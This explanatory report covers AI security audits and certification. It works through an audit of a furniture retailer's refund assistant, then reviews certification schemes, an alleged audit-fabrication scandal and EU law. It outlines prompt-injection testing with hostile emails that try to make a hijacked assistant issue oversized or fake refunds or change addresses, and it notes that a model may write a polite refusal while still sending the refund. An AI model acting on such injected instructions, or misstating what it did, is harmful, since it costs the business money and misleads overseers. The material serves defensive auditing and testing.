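CERT-In defines a non-conformity as a failure to meet prescribed standards, regulatory requirements or internal policies. The auditor and the retailer agree on criteria of each kind: EN 304 223, CERT-In's rules on AI systems, and the retailer's refund policy, which limits the assistant's refunds to 200 euros. The auditor also borrows steps from the Cloud Security Alliance's guidelines, but only as a method. The retailer never agreed to meet the Alliance's matrix, so the auditor cannot record a failure to meet it as a non-conformity.

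Two weeks before the visit, the auditor sends a list of the evidence needed. CERT-In's general rules require audit evidence to be accurate, relevant and sufficient, and the auditor has to attach it to the report. Payment records are stronger evidence than a policy, because the retailer can write a policy the night before the visit but would struggle to fake five months of records that its bank also holds. The most reliable evidence is what the auditor sees during a test.

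The auditor interviews staff next to learn where to look. The Cloud Security Alliance suggests starting with the heads of engineering and security, and asking what the application does, how its parts fit together and which models it uses. When the auditor asks how the retailer enforces the 200-euro limit, an engineer replies that it is "in the system". Asked to show it, the engineer opens the system prompt and points to a sentence telling the model not to refund more than 200 euros. The auditor has not proved anything yet, but now knows which setting to inspect.

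The full audit covers all 72 provisions of EN 304 223. The table shows six of them.

| Provision | Evidence requested | What the auditor found | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1.2-6, permissions ("shall") | Each permission with the reason for it; the risk assessment; the account's settings | The account has a clerk's rights: refunds of up to 2,000 euros and changes of delivery address. The risk assessment assumes a limit of 200 euros | Non-conformity |
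| 5.2.3-3, re-run evaluations ("shall") | Results of evaluations that the retailer ran on the model | Only scores published by the model's owner | Non-conformity |
| 5.2.4-3, log of prompt changes ("should") | The change history and the prompt now in use | 23 dated entries, but one sentence in the live prompt is in none of them | Recommendation partly followed |
| 5.2.5-1, security testing ("shall") | Threat model, test plan, test emails, results and release date | 300 hostile emails before release, none successful | Conforms |
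| 5.2.5-2.1, independent testers ("should") | Names and jobs of the testers | The two engineers who built the assistant | Recommendation not followed |
| 5.4.2-1, logging ("shall") | The log, its retention setting and the payment records | Every refund of the past 90 days is in the log; the system deletes older entries | Conforms |

**Permissions.** The auditor reads the account's settings in the live system without changing anything, confirms that the staging copy has the same settings, and tests them there. Bypassing the model, the auditor directly sends the retailer's program the commands that a hijacked model would send. A refund of 950 euros for a sofa goes through, but the order system refuses one of 2,500 euros. A command to look up another customer's order fails because the program compares each order with the sender's address. A command to change a delivery address works, although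 the assistant has no such function, because the engineers had planned one and left the command in place. The order lookup meets the provision, but the refund and address commands do not.

**Logging.** The auditor starts from the payment records and looks for each refund in the log, because starting from the log would not reveal missing entries. Both lists are electronic, so a short program can check all 5,382 refunds from the past 90 days. Each one has a matching log entry. The payment records also show that the assistant has never issued a refund of more than 200 euros.

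The log meets EN 304 223, which sets no retention period, but breaks CERT-In's rule that firms keep logs for 180 days. Hindustan Times' *Cert-In issues AI security audit guidelines, sets 4-tier risk framework* reports that AI audits now cover compliance with this rule, so the auditor records a non-conformity against it.

**Prompt changes.** The auditor compares the prompt in use with the latest version in the change history. The live prompt has an extra sentence that a manager added during the Christmas rush. It tells the assistant to stop asking for photographs of damaged goods, which makes false claims easier. Nobody can tell which refunds the change affected, because the log does not record which prompt was in use. An auditor following the Cloud Security Alliance's steps would have found this gap, since they include looking for logs tagged with the deployed version.

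Provision 5.2.4-3 is only a recommendation, so the missing entry is not a non-conformity under it. However, provision 5.1.2-3 requires Developers to keep an audit trail that includes the management of prompts, so the auditor records the non-conformity under 5.1.2-3.

**Testing.** The retailer's engineers wrote the 300 hostile emails from their threat model, which lists indirect prompt injection. Some emails ask for a refund on an order that never existed, and others ask for a refund of more than 200 euros. The auditor confirms that the tests took place before the release and that the engineers had written down beforehand what would count as a success. Because the prompt has changed since then, the auditor sends all 300 emails again in staging, using the live prompt and the same version of the model. The auditor counts the commands the model issues, not its replies, since an assistant can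 write a polite refusal and still send the refund. As in the first tests, no attack succeeds.

CERT-In's general rules discourage testing that relies only on automated tools, so the auditor also reads the emails. The emails are rewordings of 12 ideas, all in English or Dutch, and none has an attachment. These limitations don't change the verdict on the provision, but the report has to mention them.

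**Independent testers.** The retailer explains that outside testers were too expensive, and the auditor records this as the retailer's reason for not following the recommendation. The auditor's repeat of the 300 emails does not replace independent testing, because the engineers who built the assistant also chose the attacks. They are unlikely to have thought of attacks they overlooked when building the defences.

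**Evaluations.** The owner publishes the model's scores on several evaluations, including AgentDojo. The retailer has these scores on file and believed they were enough, as ETSI's guide suggests. The auditor records a non-conformity because nobody at the retailer has re-run any evaluation, even though AgentDojo is public and the retailer could have run it through the API.

### Why the assistant can pass on testing and fail on permissions

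The retailer's managers find the results contradictory. They ask how the permissions can be a problem if 300 attacks could not make the assistant misuse them.

To meet provision 5.2.5-1, the retailer had to test the assistant before release, but the assistant did not have to pass. The retailer had a threat model, derived tests from it, ran them before release and kept the results.

Provision 5.1.2-6 concerns what the assistant can do, whether or not anyone has made it do so. The assistant's work requires refunds of up to 200 euros, but its account allows refunds of up to 2,000 euros. The account also allows changes of address, which the work does not require. The auditor can establish this from the account's settings, and failed attacks would not change it. The retailer also never assessed the risk of these extra rights.

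The 300 failed attacks are also weaker evidence of security than the managers think. Even if all 300 were independent, the true success rate could be as high as 1%. If the 25 or so rewordings of each idea always succeed or fail together, it could be as high as 22%. Suppose 1,000 hostile emails arrive in a year, 1% of them succeed, and each success produces one refund. If the order system limited each refund to 200 euros, the retailer would lose at most 2,000 euros. With the present account, it could lose 20,000 euros, plus the value of any sofas that refunded customers kept.

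The permissions also matter in situations that the tests don't cover. An engineer might make a mistake in the program, an employee might copy the account's key, or the model's owner might release a version that is easier to manipulate. A limit in the order system works in all these cases because it does not depend on the model's behaviour. Adding it takes one change to the account's settings, without making the model more robust.

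### Writing the findings and setting deadlines

A finding should let someone who was not present understand what is wrong and check it. The auditor words the one on permissions as follows:

Provision 5.1.2-6 requires that an AI system has only the permissions it needs, and that the firm has assessed their risk. The assistant's account can issue refunds of up to 2,000 euros and change delivery addresses. Its work requires refunds of up to 200 euros and no address changes. On 5 March, a command to refund 950 euros succeeded in staging (evidence 14). The retailer created the account by copying a clerk's, because it has no procedure for software accounts. A hostile email that hijacked the assistant could cause losses of up to 2,000 euros per refund. We found no refund above 200 euros since launch.

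The sentence about copying the clerk's account is the most useful one for the retailer because it describes the root cause of the finding, which CERT-In distinguishes from the symptoms. If the retailer only lowers the limit, its next piece of software may receive a clerk's rights in the same way. The auditor therefore recommends setting a rule for software accounts and checking the existing ones.

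CERT-In's general rules require two scores for each vulnerability in a report. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates severity from 0 to 10, and the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a software vulnerability. The auditor uses CVSS version 3.1 and rates the refund problem 7.5, which is high but not critical. The problem has no EPSS score because EPSS covers publicly catalogued software flaws, not a wrong setting at one retailer, so the auditor should write "not available" rather than estimate a probability.

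The Cloud Security Alliance's guidelines call for firms to deal with findings according to how serious they are, but set no number of days. The auditor and the retailer agree on these deadlines, counted from the report on 20 March:

- seven days to lower the refund limit in the order system and remove the right to change addresses, with a clerk approving every refund until then
- 30 days for the rule on software accounts and for a procedure that prevents unrecorded prompt changes
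- 60 days to run evaluations on the model.

The retailer extends its log retention on 16 March, before the report is out. The change takes a minute, but it does not restore the entries that the system has already deleted. The log goes back only to mid-December, so it cannot cover 180 days until 14 June.

The auditor gives an unsatisfactory opinion because anyone with an email address could try to exploit the refund problem. Under CERT-In's AI guidelines, the retailer now needs a new audit within three months. They schedule it for 15 to 17 June, when the log should be long enough.

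At the retest, the auditor repeats the four commands and adds some that a hasty repair might miss, such as a refund of 201 euros and two refunds of 150 euros on the same order. An ordinary refund of 40 euros should still work. The auditor then confirms that the live system's settings match the staging copy's, since the Alliance's steps include verifying a fix after deployment. If the retailer has dealt with every finding, the auditor can issue a closure report. CERT-In's rule on fees matters here because an auditor paid only on closure has a reason to overlook a 201-euro refund that still goes through.

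Changes made before the retest could complicate it. *The New CERT-In Audit Guidelines* (Das, 2025) explains that CERT-In's general rules require an audit before major changes, such as a move to new technology, go live. Lowering a refund limit is a minor change. Replacing the model would probably be a major one, but the owner of a rented model may decide when that happens. The retailer can follow the rule only if its contract lets it stay on the old version until an auditor has examined the new one.

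### What the auditor cannot see

The auditor has no access to the model's training data or weights, or to the computers its owner trained it on. EN 304 223 recommends but does not require that the retailer make sure its provider follows the standard (5.1.2-7), and that the model's owner share its test findings (5.2.5-3) and document the sources of its training data (5.2.4-1.1). The owner must give the retailer the information it needs to guide its users, but this need not include where the training data came from. The retailer can therefore meet every requirement without learning anything about that data, so the gap is a limit of the audit and not a finding against the retailer.

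The retailer has three kinds of evidence about the model: reports by the owner's auditors, rights in the contract, and its own tests through the API. The table shows how much each one helps.

| Question | Evidence available to the retailer | Does it fill the gap? |
|---|---|---|
| Did anyone poison the training data? | A general description of the sources | No |
| Who can copy or change the weights? | The owner's SOC 2 report | Partly; it covers the computers that run the model, but not those used for training |
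| Can a hostile email hijack the model? | The owner's scores and the retailer's tests | Partly; only for attacks like those in the tests |
| Has the model changed? | A contract clause that fixes the version and promises 60 days' notice | Yes, if the owner keeps to it |
| Does the owner keep customers' emails? | A contract clause limiting storage to 30 days, and the SOC 2 report on storage | Mostly |
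| Would the retailer learn of a break-in at the owner? | A contract clause promising notice within 72 hours | Only if the owner notices the break-in |

The SOC 2 report is the strongest document on the list, because an independent accountant tested the controls it describes. The auditor still has to read its scope statement, dates and exceptions before relying on it. The report covers "the API service and storage of customer data" for the year to 30 September, which ended before the assistant was launched. The owner supplies a letter stating that nothing important has changed since, but the accountant has not checked the letter.

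The SOC 2 report also lists what the owner expects of its customers, including that they protect their API keys. If the retailer left its key in a shared folder, the owner's controls would not help. The auditor therefore checks where the retailer stores the key and who can read it. The Legal 500 similarly notes of CERT-In's AI guidelines that a supplier's report may be relevant evidence, but a business still has to understand the risks of its own deployment.

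The Quint recommends contracts that secure audit rights, notice of changes and prompt incident alerts. The retailer's contract includes the last two, but its only audit right is to request existing reports. A furniture shop is unlikely to negotiate more from a large AI company. An inspection would also do little to uncover a backdoor, because nobody can find one by reading a model's weights and the training data is too large for a visiting auditor to check. It would be more useful for learning who has access to the weights and whether the owner records changes to them.

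### How the report should word its limits

Readers of an audit report often remember only the conclusion, so the report should state the audit's limits beside it, not in an appendix. The auditor should also avoid true sentences that mislead. "We found no problems with the training data" is true because the auditor never looked at the data, but most readers would assume someone had.

| Wording to avoid | Wording that the evidence supports |
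|---|---|
| The assistant is secure against prompt injection. | We sent 300 hostile emails, based on 12 ideas, in English and Dutch and without attachments. None led to an unauthorised refund or lookup. We did not test emails in Hindi, which pass through a translation service. |
| We found no problems with the training data. | We did not examine the model's training data or weights, and we give no opinion on them. |
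| The supplier has adequate security. | We read the supplier's SOC 2 report for the year to 30 September. It does not cover the systems used to train the model. We did not test the supplier's controls. |
| The retailer's AI is not compliant. | On 13 March, the support assistant did not meet provisions 5.1.2-3, 5.1.2-6 and 5.2.3-3 of EN 304 223. It also did not meet CERT-In's rule on keeping logs. |

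The report should give the model version and the date of the prompt, and list the events after which its test results no longer apply. For this assistant, these events include a new model version, a new command such as one for cancelling orders, and a connection to another data source. Without such a list, the retailer could show the report to a business partner a year later, when little of what the auditor tested is still in use.

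### Where two competent auditors could differ

The verdict on evaluations (5.2.3-3) is the most debatable of the six. Another auditor could argue that the 300 hostile emails were an evaluation of the released model, and a more relevant one than AgentDojo because they tested the work the assistant does. The stricter reading fits the word "re-run" better. Either reading is defensible if the auditor explains the choice.

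The risk tier depends on how the auditor defines "privileged access". An auditor who reserves the term for administrator rights would not apply the trigger, and the assistant would stay in the moderate tier unless its scores alone put it in a higher one. The retailer will have a stronger case for the moderate tier once it has reduced the account's rights.

The severity rating is also debatable. The CVSS score of 7.5 assumes that the attack is easy to carry out. An auditor who gave weight to the 300 failures could rate it as difficult, because its success depends on how the model responds. The score would then fall to 5.9, which is medium. That auditor might give a satisfactory opinion with one serious reservation, and the retailer would not need a new audit within three months.

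A shared test method would reduce these differences. The Future of Privacy Forum's *ETSI's consumer IoT cybersecurity 'conformance assessments'* quotes a statement in which Germany's Federal Office for Information Security credits ETSI's test specification for consumer devices with making results comparable. The test specification planned for EN 304 223 could determine what counts as re-running an evaluation, but not the tier or the opinion, which come from CERT-In's guidelines.

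The auditors should agree on the facts. CERT-In expects auditors to keep working notes on their methods, evidence and preliminary findings so that others can review the conclusions. Using the exact commands and settings from those notes, a second auditor could send the same 950-euro refund request to the staging system as it was in March, and the refund would go through again.

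## Who may certify AI security and what a certificate shows

Most of the furniture retailer's business partners will never read its audit report. They would rather see a certificate, whose value depends on who issued it and what the issuer examined.

### Who checks the certifier

Private certification bodies, not ISO, audit companies and award certificates, as the think tank CEPA explains. Accreditation bodies check the certifiers. Examples are the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB) in the US, the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) and India's National Accreditation Board for Certification Bodies (NABCB). These bodies read a certifier's procedures, watch its auditors at work, and can suspend or withdraw its accreditation. They also evaluate one another under international agreements, so that a certificate from one country is accepted in another.

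The certifier checks a sample of the firm's records, and the accreditation body checks a sample of the certifier's files. The accreditation body does not audit the firm again, so it will probably miss anything the certifier missed.

A customer can check both a certificate and the certifier that issued it. If the insurer receives an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from a software supplier, it can look up the certifier with the accreditation body. ANAB's *Management Systems Certification Bodies Directory* lists accredited certifiers separately from applicants and from those whose accreditation ANAB has suspended or withdrawn. The insurer should also check that the accreditation covers ISO/IEC 42001, because a certifier with a long record in ISO/IEC 27001 may not yet be accredited for the newer standard. It can then ask the certifier whether the certificate is still valid and what it covers. Certifiers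 have to answer such questions, except in rare cases where a client has asked them to limit access. ANAB gives one reason for such checks on its page *Artificial Intelligence*, where it warns that it has no affiliation with an organisation called AQAI.

### What ISO requires of those who certify

ISO/IEC 17021-1 sets the rules for certifying any management system. In July 2025, ISO published ISO/IEC 42006, which adds rules for certifying AI management systems (ISO, 2025). To be accredited in India, a certifier must complete a checklist in NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), showing how its documents meet each clause of both standards.

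Certification runs in three-year cycles. In stage 1 of the first audit, the certifier reads the firm's documents, including its risk assessment and AI policy, and decides whether the firm is ready for stage 2. In stage 2, it checks whether the firm follows its own policies and whether the management system works. Smaller surveillance audits follow in the first and second years, and a full recertification audit in the third.

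If the auditors find a major nonconformity, the certifier must verify that the firm has corrected it before granting the certificate. For a minor one, the certifier only has to accept the firm's plan to correct it. A newly certified firm can therefore still have known problems. If a certifier had treated the assistant's excessive refund rights as an isolated slip, and therefore minor, the retailer could have been certified while the assistant could still refund 2,000 euros.

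The people who decide on a certificate must not have carried out the audit. A certifier may not advise a client on its management system or carry out its internal audits. ISO/IEC 42006 extends this ban to advice on AI, information security, data protection and risk management. It also forbids certifiers to outsource the work.

These rules would have changed the retailer's report, in which the auditor traced the refund problem to a copy of a clerk's account and recommended a rule for software accounts. A certification auditor may not suggest the cause of a nonconformity or a specific solution, because the certifier might later have to judge its own advice. The firm has to analyse the cause itself, and the certifier reviews the analysis. This protects the certifier's independence but gives less help to small firms with little expertise.

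ISO/IEC 42006 also requires the certifier to ask before the audit whether the client will withhold anything, such as source code or raw data. If the certifier concludes that it can't properly audit the management system without this material, the audit can't take place until the client grants access. The model's owner in the retailer's case would have faced this question if it had applied for a certificate. However, a certifier could reasonably decide that it can judge a management system without seeing any training data.

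Each certificate must give the version of the statement of applicability it is based on. It must also state that it does not authorise labelling products, processes or services. The supplier can tell the insurer that it has a certified AI management system, but it may not print the certifier's mark on the software.

### How many certifiers and certificates there are

ANAB opened its programme for ISO/IEC 42001 in January 2024. ANSI's *ISO/IEC 42001 AI Management Systems* reported early on that 15 certifiers had applied and a few were close to accreditation. ANAB now also applies ISO/IEC 42006, according to its page *ISO/IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management Systems*.

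Announcements by certifiers and the press document at least six accredited bodies:

- BSI, a British certifier, has accreditation from UKAS, ANAB and the Dutch accreditation body RvA (BSI, 2026)
- ANAB has accredited DEKRA, as *International AI Management System (AIMS) ISO/IEC 42001* (2025) announces, and also DQS (2026) and Perry Johnson Registrars
- the Italian body Accredia has accredited Bureau Veritas, whose *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification* (2026) dates from July
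- the Joint Accreditation System of Australia and New Zealand has accredited A Good Certification Group, one of four certifiers it had accredited for this standard by 10 September 2026, according to Lagonsin (2026), in *A Good Certification Group wins AI standard accreditation*.

The other three of those four may include companies already on this list, so the announcements document between six and nine certifiers. The actual number is probably higher, because not every certifier issues a press release. Sources also disagree on dates. CEPA places UKAS's accreditation of BSI in January 2026, but BSI announced it on 25 November 2025 in ITWeb's *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA to deliver certification* (2025).

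NovelVista, a training company, cites industry estimates of about 350 certified organisations worldwide by mid-2026 and notes that ISO keeps no official consolidated count. The figure is useful only as an order of magnitude, and it is unclear whether accredited bodies issued all of the certificates.

### What each scheme certifies

Firms can choose among several schemes, and a customer may see all of them described as "AI certification". They cover different things.

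| Scheme | What it covers | For how long | Whose testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | The AI management system of an organisation, or of the part in scope | Three years, with an audit each year | A certifier interviews staff, observes processes and samples records |
| SOC 2 report | A service provider's controls for a described service | One date (Type I) or a past period, often up to a year (Type II) | An accountant examines the controls and, for Type II, tests how they operated |
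| Cloud Security Alliance, STAR for AI | A provider's AI services, measured against the AI Controls Matrix | One year for a self-assessment | The provider answers a questionnaire; the higher level also relies on an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate |
| HITRUST AI security certification | An AI system in use, with the environment it runs in | One or two years, depending on the general assessment it accompanies | An approved outside assessor, whose work HITRUST reviews |
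| AIUC-1 | An AI agent | One year | Outside experts, who attack the agent at least every three months |

None of these schemes certifies a specific version of a model. AIUC-1 comes closest, but an update made the day after a test can go unexamined for three months. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate may stay valid while the firm replaces its model several times, as long as it manages each change properly.

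A certificate may cover only some of a company's services. According to AWS News' *AWS successfully completed its first surveillance audit for ISO 42001:2023 with no findings* (2026), the certificate held by Amazon Web Services (AWS) covers only Amazon Bedrock, Q Business, Textract and Transcribe. A customer that uses any other AWS service for AI can't rely on it. Bedrock gives customers access to models from several companies, but the certificate concerns how AWS manages the service and provides little information about how those companies trained their models.

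A scheme for products would need different rules. ISO/IEC (2025) explains that a product certification scheme under ISO/IEC 17065 can use an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, so that the assessor doesn't examine the same procedures twice. The product would still need tests with pass criteria.

### The client pays and chooses the scope

A firm that wants a certificate chooses its certifier, pays it and can move to a competitor. A strict certifier may therefore lose clients to a lenient one. To address this, ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires certifiers to examine their sources of income, document threats to their impartiality and consult interested parties about those threats. These duties help an accreditation body see the pressure but do not remove it, because the client still pays the certifier.

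An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much the rules for auditors can matter. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions, and the auditors often reported figures just below the legal limit when the true ones were above it. In a study published in 2013, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan changed the rules for a randomly chosen group of factories. They assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. These changes made auditors 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories polluted less.

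The result may not carry over in full, because much of an AI audit is judgement, while someone else can repeat an emission reading. But an accreditation body could try the remedy cheaply by repeating a sample of each certifier's audits without notice. None of the schemes in the table assigns auditors at random. HITRUST reviews every assessment itself, which helps, though its income also depends on clients who want to pass.

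Clients also choose the scope of certification, within limits. Under ISO/IEC 42006, the certifier must ensure that the scope includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system, and that the risk assessment covers connections to services outside the scope. The insurer could not get a certificate that covers the team writing the claims assistant's prompts but omits the policy database the assistant reads. It could still get one that covers a single harmless chatbot and omits the claims assistant.

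### Few assessors know machine learning

ISO/IEC 42006 sets minimum qualifications for auditors. Each auditor needs at least four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, at least a year of work related to AI systems, and 24 hours of training on auditing AI management systems. Each also needs experience of at least ten audit days or three complete management system audits in the past five years. The team as a whole must understand the techniques used in the client's systems, such as machine learning.

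These requirements are reasonable for judging an organisation but weak for judging an AI system's security. An auditor could spend the required year of work "related to AI systems" writing policies, and need never have attacked a model. The team must know about impact assessment, risk assessment, data quality and bias, but about information security only "if applicable". A certifier can bring in a technical expert, but an auditor must accompany them.

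Experienced auditors are also scarce because ISO/IEC 42001 is so new. An audit team leader normally needs to have taken part in three ISO/IEC 42001 audits, but until the end of 2027 three ISO/IEC 27001 audits are enough. A supplier certified this year may therefore have had a lead auditor who had never audited an AI management system before.

Personal qualifications can confuse customers further. GSDC's *ISO 42001 Auditor Roadmap* advertises a credential that takes four to eight weeks of part-time study and an online exam with a 65% pass mark. Experience of internal audits is "a bonus, not mandatory". The credential shows that holders have learned the standard, but it does not by itself qualify them under ISO/IEC 42006 or allow them to issue a certificate to a company.

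### Reports that proved unreliable

Documents are the easiest evidence to prepare for an audit. The most prominent recent allegation of fabricated audit documents concerns Delve, a start-up that sells software to help companies obtain SOC 2 reports and ISO/IEC 27001 certificates. In March 2026, the anonymous writer DeepDelver alleged in *Delve* (2026) that the company supplied customers in bulk with invented evidence, including minutes of board meetings that had never taken place, and wrote the auditors' conclusions before any auditor had reviewed the evidence.

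DeepDelver, who claims to work for a former customer of Delve, describes accepting ten ready-made risks as that customer's risk assessment. Delve's software also published a page listing the customer's security measures before the customer had done any of the work. According to DeepDelver, more than 99% of Delve's customers over six months used one of two audit firms, and Delve told customers that none of them had ever failed an audit.

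The allegations rest partly on a leaked spreadsheet with links to draft reports. Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal*, a post by another compliance company, counts 494 SOC 2 reports in the leaked material. Delve disputes the claims and, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*, attributes the similarity of the reports to standard industry templates. Auditors do reuse descriptions of controls and tests, so templates could explain the similar wording, but they would not explain a finished conclusion that predates the evidence. The order in which the documents were created therefore matters most, and unless a regulator or court establishes that order, the claims remain allegations.

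IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) notes that if the reports are flawed, liability may fall on the companies that relied on them. In the opinion piece *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How* (2026), Chio, the head of a software company, sees a gap between what such a report states and what happens inside the supplier.

The case concerns general security reports, and no comparable case involving an AI certificate has become public. But an ISO/IEC 42001 audit relies on the same kinds of evidence, and a language model can now write a year of plausible meeting minutes in an afternoon. The insurer can protect itself by asking the supplier for evidence that is hard to fake, such as a log entry from a date the insurer picks.

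Customers should also be suspicious of a claim that nobody fails. If every applicant passes, the certificate shows only that the firm applied and paid. AWS's surveillance audit had no findings, which could mean that its management system is excellent or that the auditors didn't look very hard. Certifiers could help customers judge such results by publishing how often they find major nonconformities.

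### Whether certified firms suffer less harm

The best-known evidence for a security baseline comes from Cyber Essentials, a British scheme launched in 2014. It requires five basic technical safeguards, including firewalls and prompt software updates, and firms renew the certificate every year. In the standard version an assessor checks a firm's answers to a questionnaire, and in Cyber Essentials Plus the assessor also tests the firm's systems.

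Researchers at Lancaster University assessed whether the safeguards would stop an outsider with ready-made tools from exploiting a sample of 200 known vulnerabilities in small firms' networks. The safeguards at least partly stopped nearly all of these attacks. This is good evidence that the safeguards work when a firm applies them properly, but it does not show how many certified firms do. In a later survey for the British government, about four in five certified organisations were confident that the safeguards protected them against common attacks. Their confidence is a poor measure of security, particularly because they had paid to be certified.

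The most impressive figure, which the British government quotes from insurance data, is that organisations with Cyber Essentials make 92% fewer claims on their cyber insurance. The figure is based on real losses, but it compares firms that chose to become certified with firms that didn't. This comparison is subject to a selection effect, because the firms that volunteer are likely to be more careful and would have had fewer incidents anyway.

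The table shows how large it can be. Suppose there are 1,000 firms, half careful and half careless. Each year, 2% of the careful firms and 10% of the careless ones have an incident. Careful firms are more likely to apply for a certificate, but in this example the certificate has no effect on incidents.

| | Careful firms | Careless firms | Expected incidents | Incident rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
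| Certified | 160 | 40 | 7.2 | 3.6% |
| Not certified | 340 | 460 | 52.8 | 6.6% |

Selection alone can leave certified firms with 45% fewer incidents, even if the certificate does nothing. A 92% gap would require a much sharper division between the groups, so the safeguards probably explain part of it. Insurance adds another distortion. Small British firms can receive cyber insurance automatically with their certificate, while others buy it because they feel at risk. If the figures include both, they compare different kinds of policyholder.

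HITRUST reports that 99.41% of the environments it had certified had no breach in 2024. It gives no rate for similar organisations that it had not certified, so nobody can tell whether this is good. The figure also counts only breaches that clients reported to HITRUST, which issues their certificates.

Research on ISO/IEC 27001 has mostly studied share prices, profits and firms' reasons for adopting the standard, and provides little direct evidence about breaches. Comparing breaches at certified and uncertified firms could make certification look more or less effective than it is, because the two groups differ in other ways. Certified firms tend to be larger and hold more valuable data, which attracts attackers, and they may notice more of their break-ins. A study could therefore find more reported breaches among certified firms even if certification made them more secure.

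Cyber Essentials is only a partial guide to AI baselines. Its safeguards work because ordinary flaws have known fixes, and about half of EN 304 223 restates similar safeguards. Prompt injection has no complete fix, so there is less reason to expect the same success against it.

No published study seems to have measured whether an AI baseline or an AI certificate reduces incidents, partly because the documents are new (ETSI adopted EN 304 223 only in December 2025) and few firms are certified. If certification cut the yearly risk of a serious incident from 10% to 5%, a study would need about 430 certified and 430 uncertified firms to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. Only an estimated 350 firms worldwide are certified. If the risk fell from 2% to 1%, the study would need about 2,300 firms in each group.

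Researchers could send the same set of new hostile emails to the assistants of certified and uncertified firms, with the firms' consent, and compare how many attacks succeed. Attacks succeed far more often than serious incidents occur, so this study could be much smaller than one that counts incidents. To remove the selection effect, researchers could offer free certification to a randomly chosen half of a group of interested firms and test all of them a year later.

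## Laws that require AI security or independent audits

Most firms are not legally required to have an AI security certificate. A voluntary baseline has legal effect when a law attaches consequences to it. Under EU law, a firm that follows certain standards counts as meeting the legal requirements they cover. In Illinois, the largest AI developers will have to follow safety frameworks that they write themselves and pay an auditor to check. India's guidelines bind firms mainly through the firms' auditors, if they bind them at all.

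### What the EU requires of high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest rules, short of a ban, on high-risk systems. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), Annex III of the Act covers areas such as recruitment, credit scoring, and risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. AI is also high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that certain other EU laws regulate, such as a medical device, a toy or a lift. The recruiting firm's screening model is clearly high-risk. The insurer's claims assistant probably isn't, because it drafts letters and doesn't set prices. The furniture retailer's support assistant isn't either. A hostile email could hijack either assistant, but the Act's security requirements for high-risk systems do not apply to them.

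Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. They must be resilient against "attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance". The provider, meaning the firm that develops a system and puts it on the market, must use technical solutions that suit the circumstances and risks. Where appropriate, these include measures against data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, evasion, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model.

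This wording is about as open as ETSI's and likewise sets no limit on successful attacks, but unlike with ETSI's, a provider can't opt out. Breaches can lead to fines of up to 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover. Italy has gone further with a decree, in force since 30 September 2026, that introduces criminal penalties for certain failures to adopt the required safeguards or human oversight in high-risk systems, according to Mondaq's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe*.

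### How a standard gains legal effect

A harmonised standard is a European standard that the European Commission has requested to support a law. According to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the Commission asks CEN, CENELEC (CEN's counterpart for electrical engineering) or ETSI to write the standard. The Commission then reviews the result and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, a firm that follows the standard has a "presumption of conformity" with the law.

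Under the presumption, an authority assumes that the recruiting firm's security measures were appropriate unless it can show otherwise, so the firm does not have to persuade the authority that they were. The presumption applies only to the legal requirements that the standard covers.

EN 18286, on quality management, was the first standard to complete this process for the AI Act. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reports that the Commission has since published the reference to the standard, which gives providers that follow it a presumption of conformity with Article 17. That article covers quality management, so following EN 18286 does not give the recruiting firm a presumption of conformity with Article 15.

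EN 304 223 is a European Standard but not a harmonised one, so following it gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act. ETSI noted in a May 2025 report on the Act that a harmonised standard needs a specific request from the EU and a citation in the Official Journal. A provider can still use evidence it gathered under EN 304 223, such as test reports and permission reviews, but it has to argue that the measures were appropriate.

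Two other EU laws offer ways to meet the security part of Article 15. The Cyber Resilience Act, whose main product requirements apply from December 2027, sets security requirements for products with digital components. A high-risk AI system that meets them, and documents this, also counts as secure under the AI Act. A certificate from an EU cybersecurity scheme can have the same effect if the scheme covers Article 15's security requirements. The European Commission's *The Cybersecurity Act 2* (2026), a proposal to reform those schemes, lists their "stalled implementation" among the problems to solve and keeps certification voluntary.

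### The draft standard for Article 15

A joint committee of CEN and CENELEC wrote prEN 18282, a draft standard meant to support the security part of Article 15. According to iTeh's catalogue of standards, the committee submitted it on 7 May 2026 for enquiry, the stage at which national standards bodies comment and vote. The German institute DIN took comments until 15 July. That month, the Luxembourg government's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026) still listed it as under development, along with prEN 18285, a framework for conformity assessment.

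The iTeh catalogue lists 12 January 2027 as the forecast publication date for prEN 18282. Publication may come later, since the draft reached the enquiry more than eight months after the catalogue's due date. If prEN 18282 is published on time and the Commission takes about four months to publish the reference to it, as it did for EN 18286, the standard would have legal effect from about May 2027.

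prEN 18282 sets out measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control each of the five kinds of attack in Article 15. The draft also defines direct and indirect prompt injection, which the provisions of EN 304 223 do not mention. However, its clause on threats to generative AI takes up about a page, while data poisoning gets more than two.

The chapter on testing is more promising for auditors. It has clauses on what a tester should assume the attacker knows, on red-team exercises and on acceptance criteria. According to its scope, the standard provides "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure achieves its goal. If these criteria are specific, auditors of high-risk systems will have a firmer basis for a verdict than ETSI gives them. But a provider may replace a technique that it cannot reasonably attain with another measure, as long as it justifies this in its technical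 documentation, and the auditor would then have to judge the justification.

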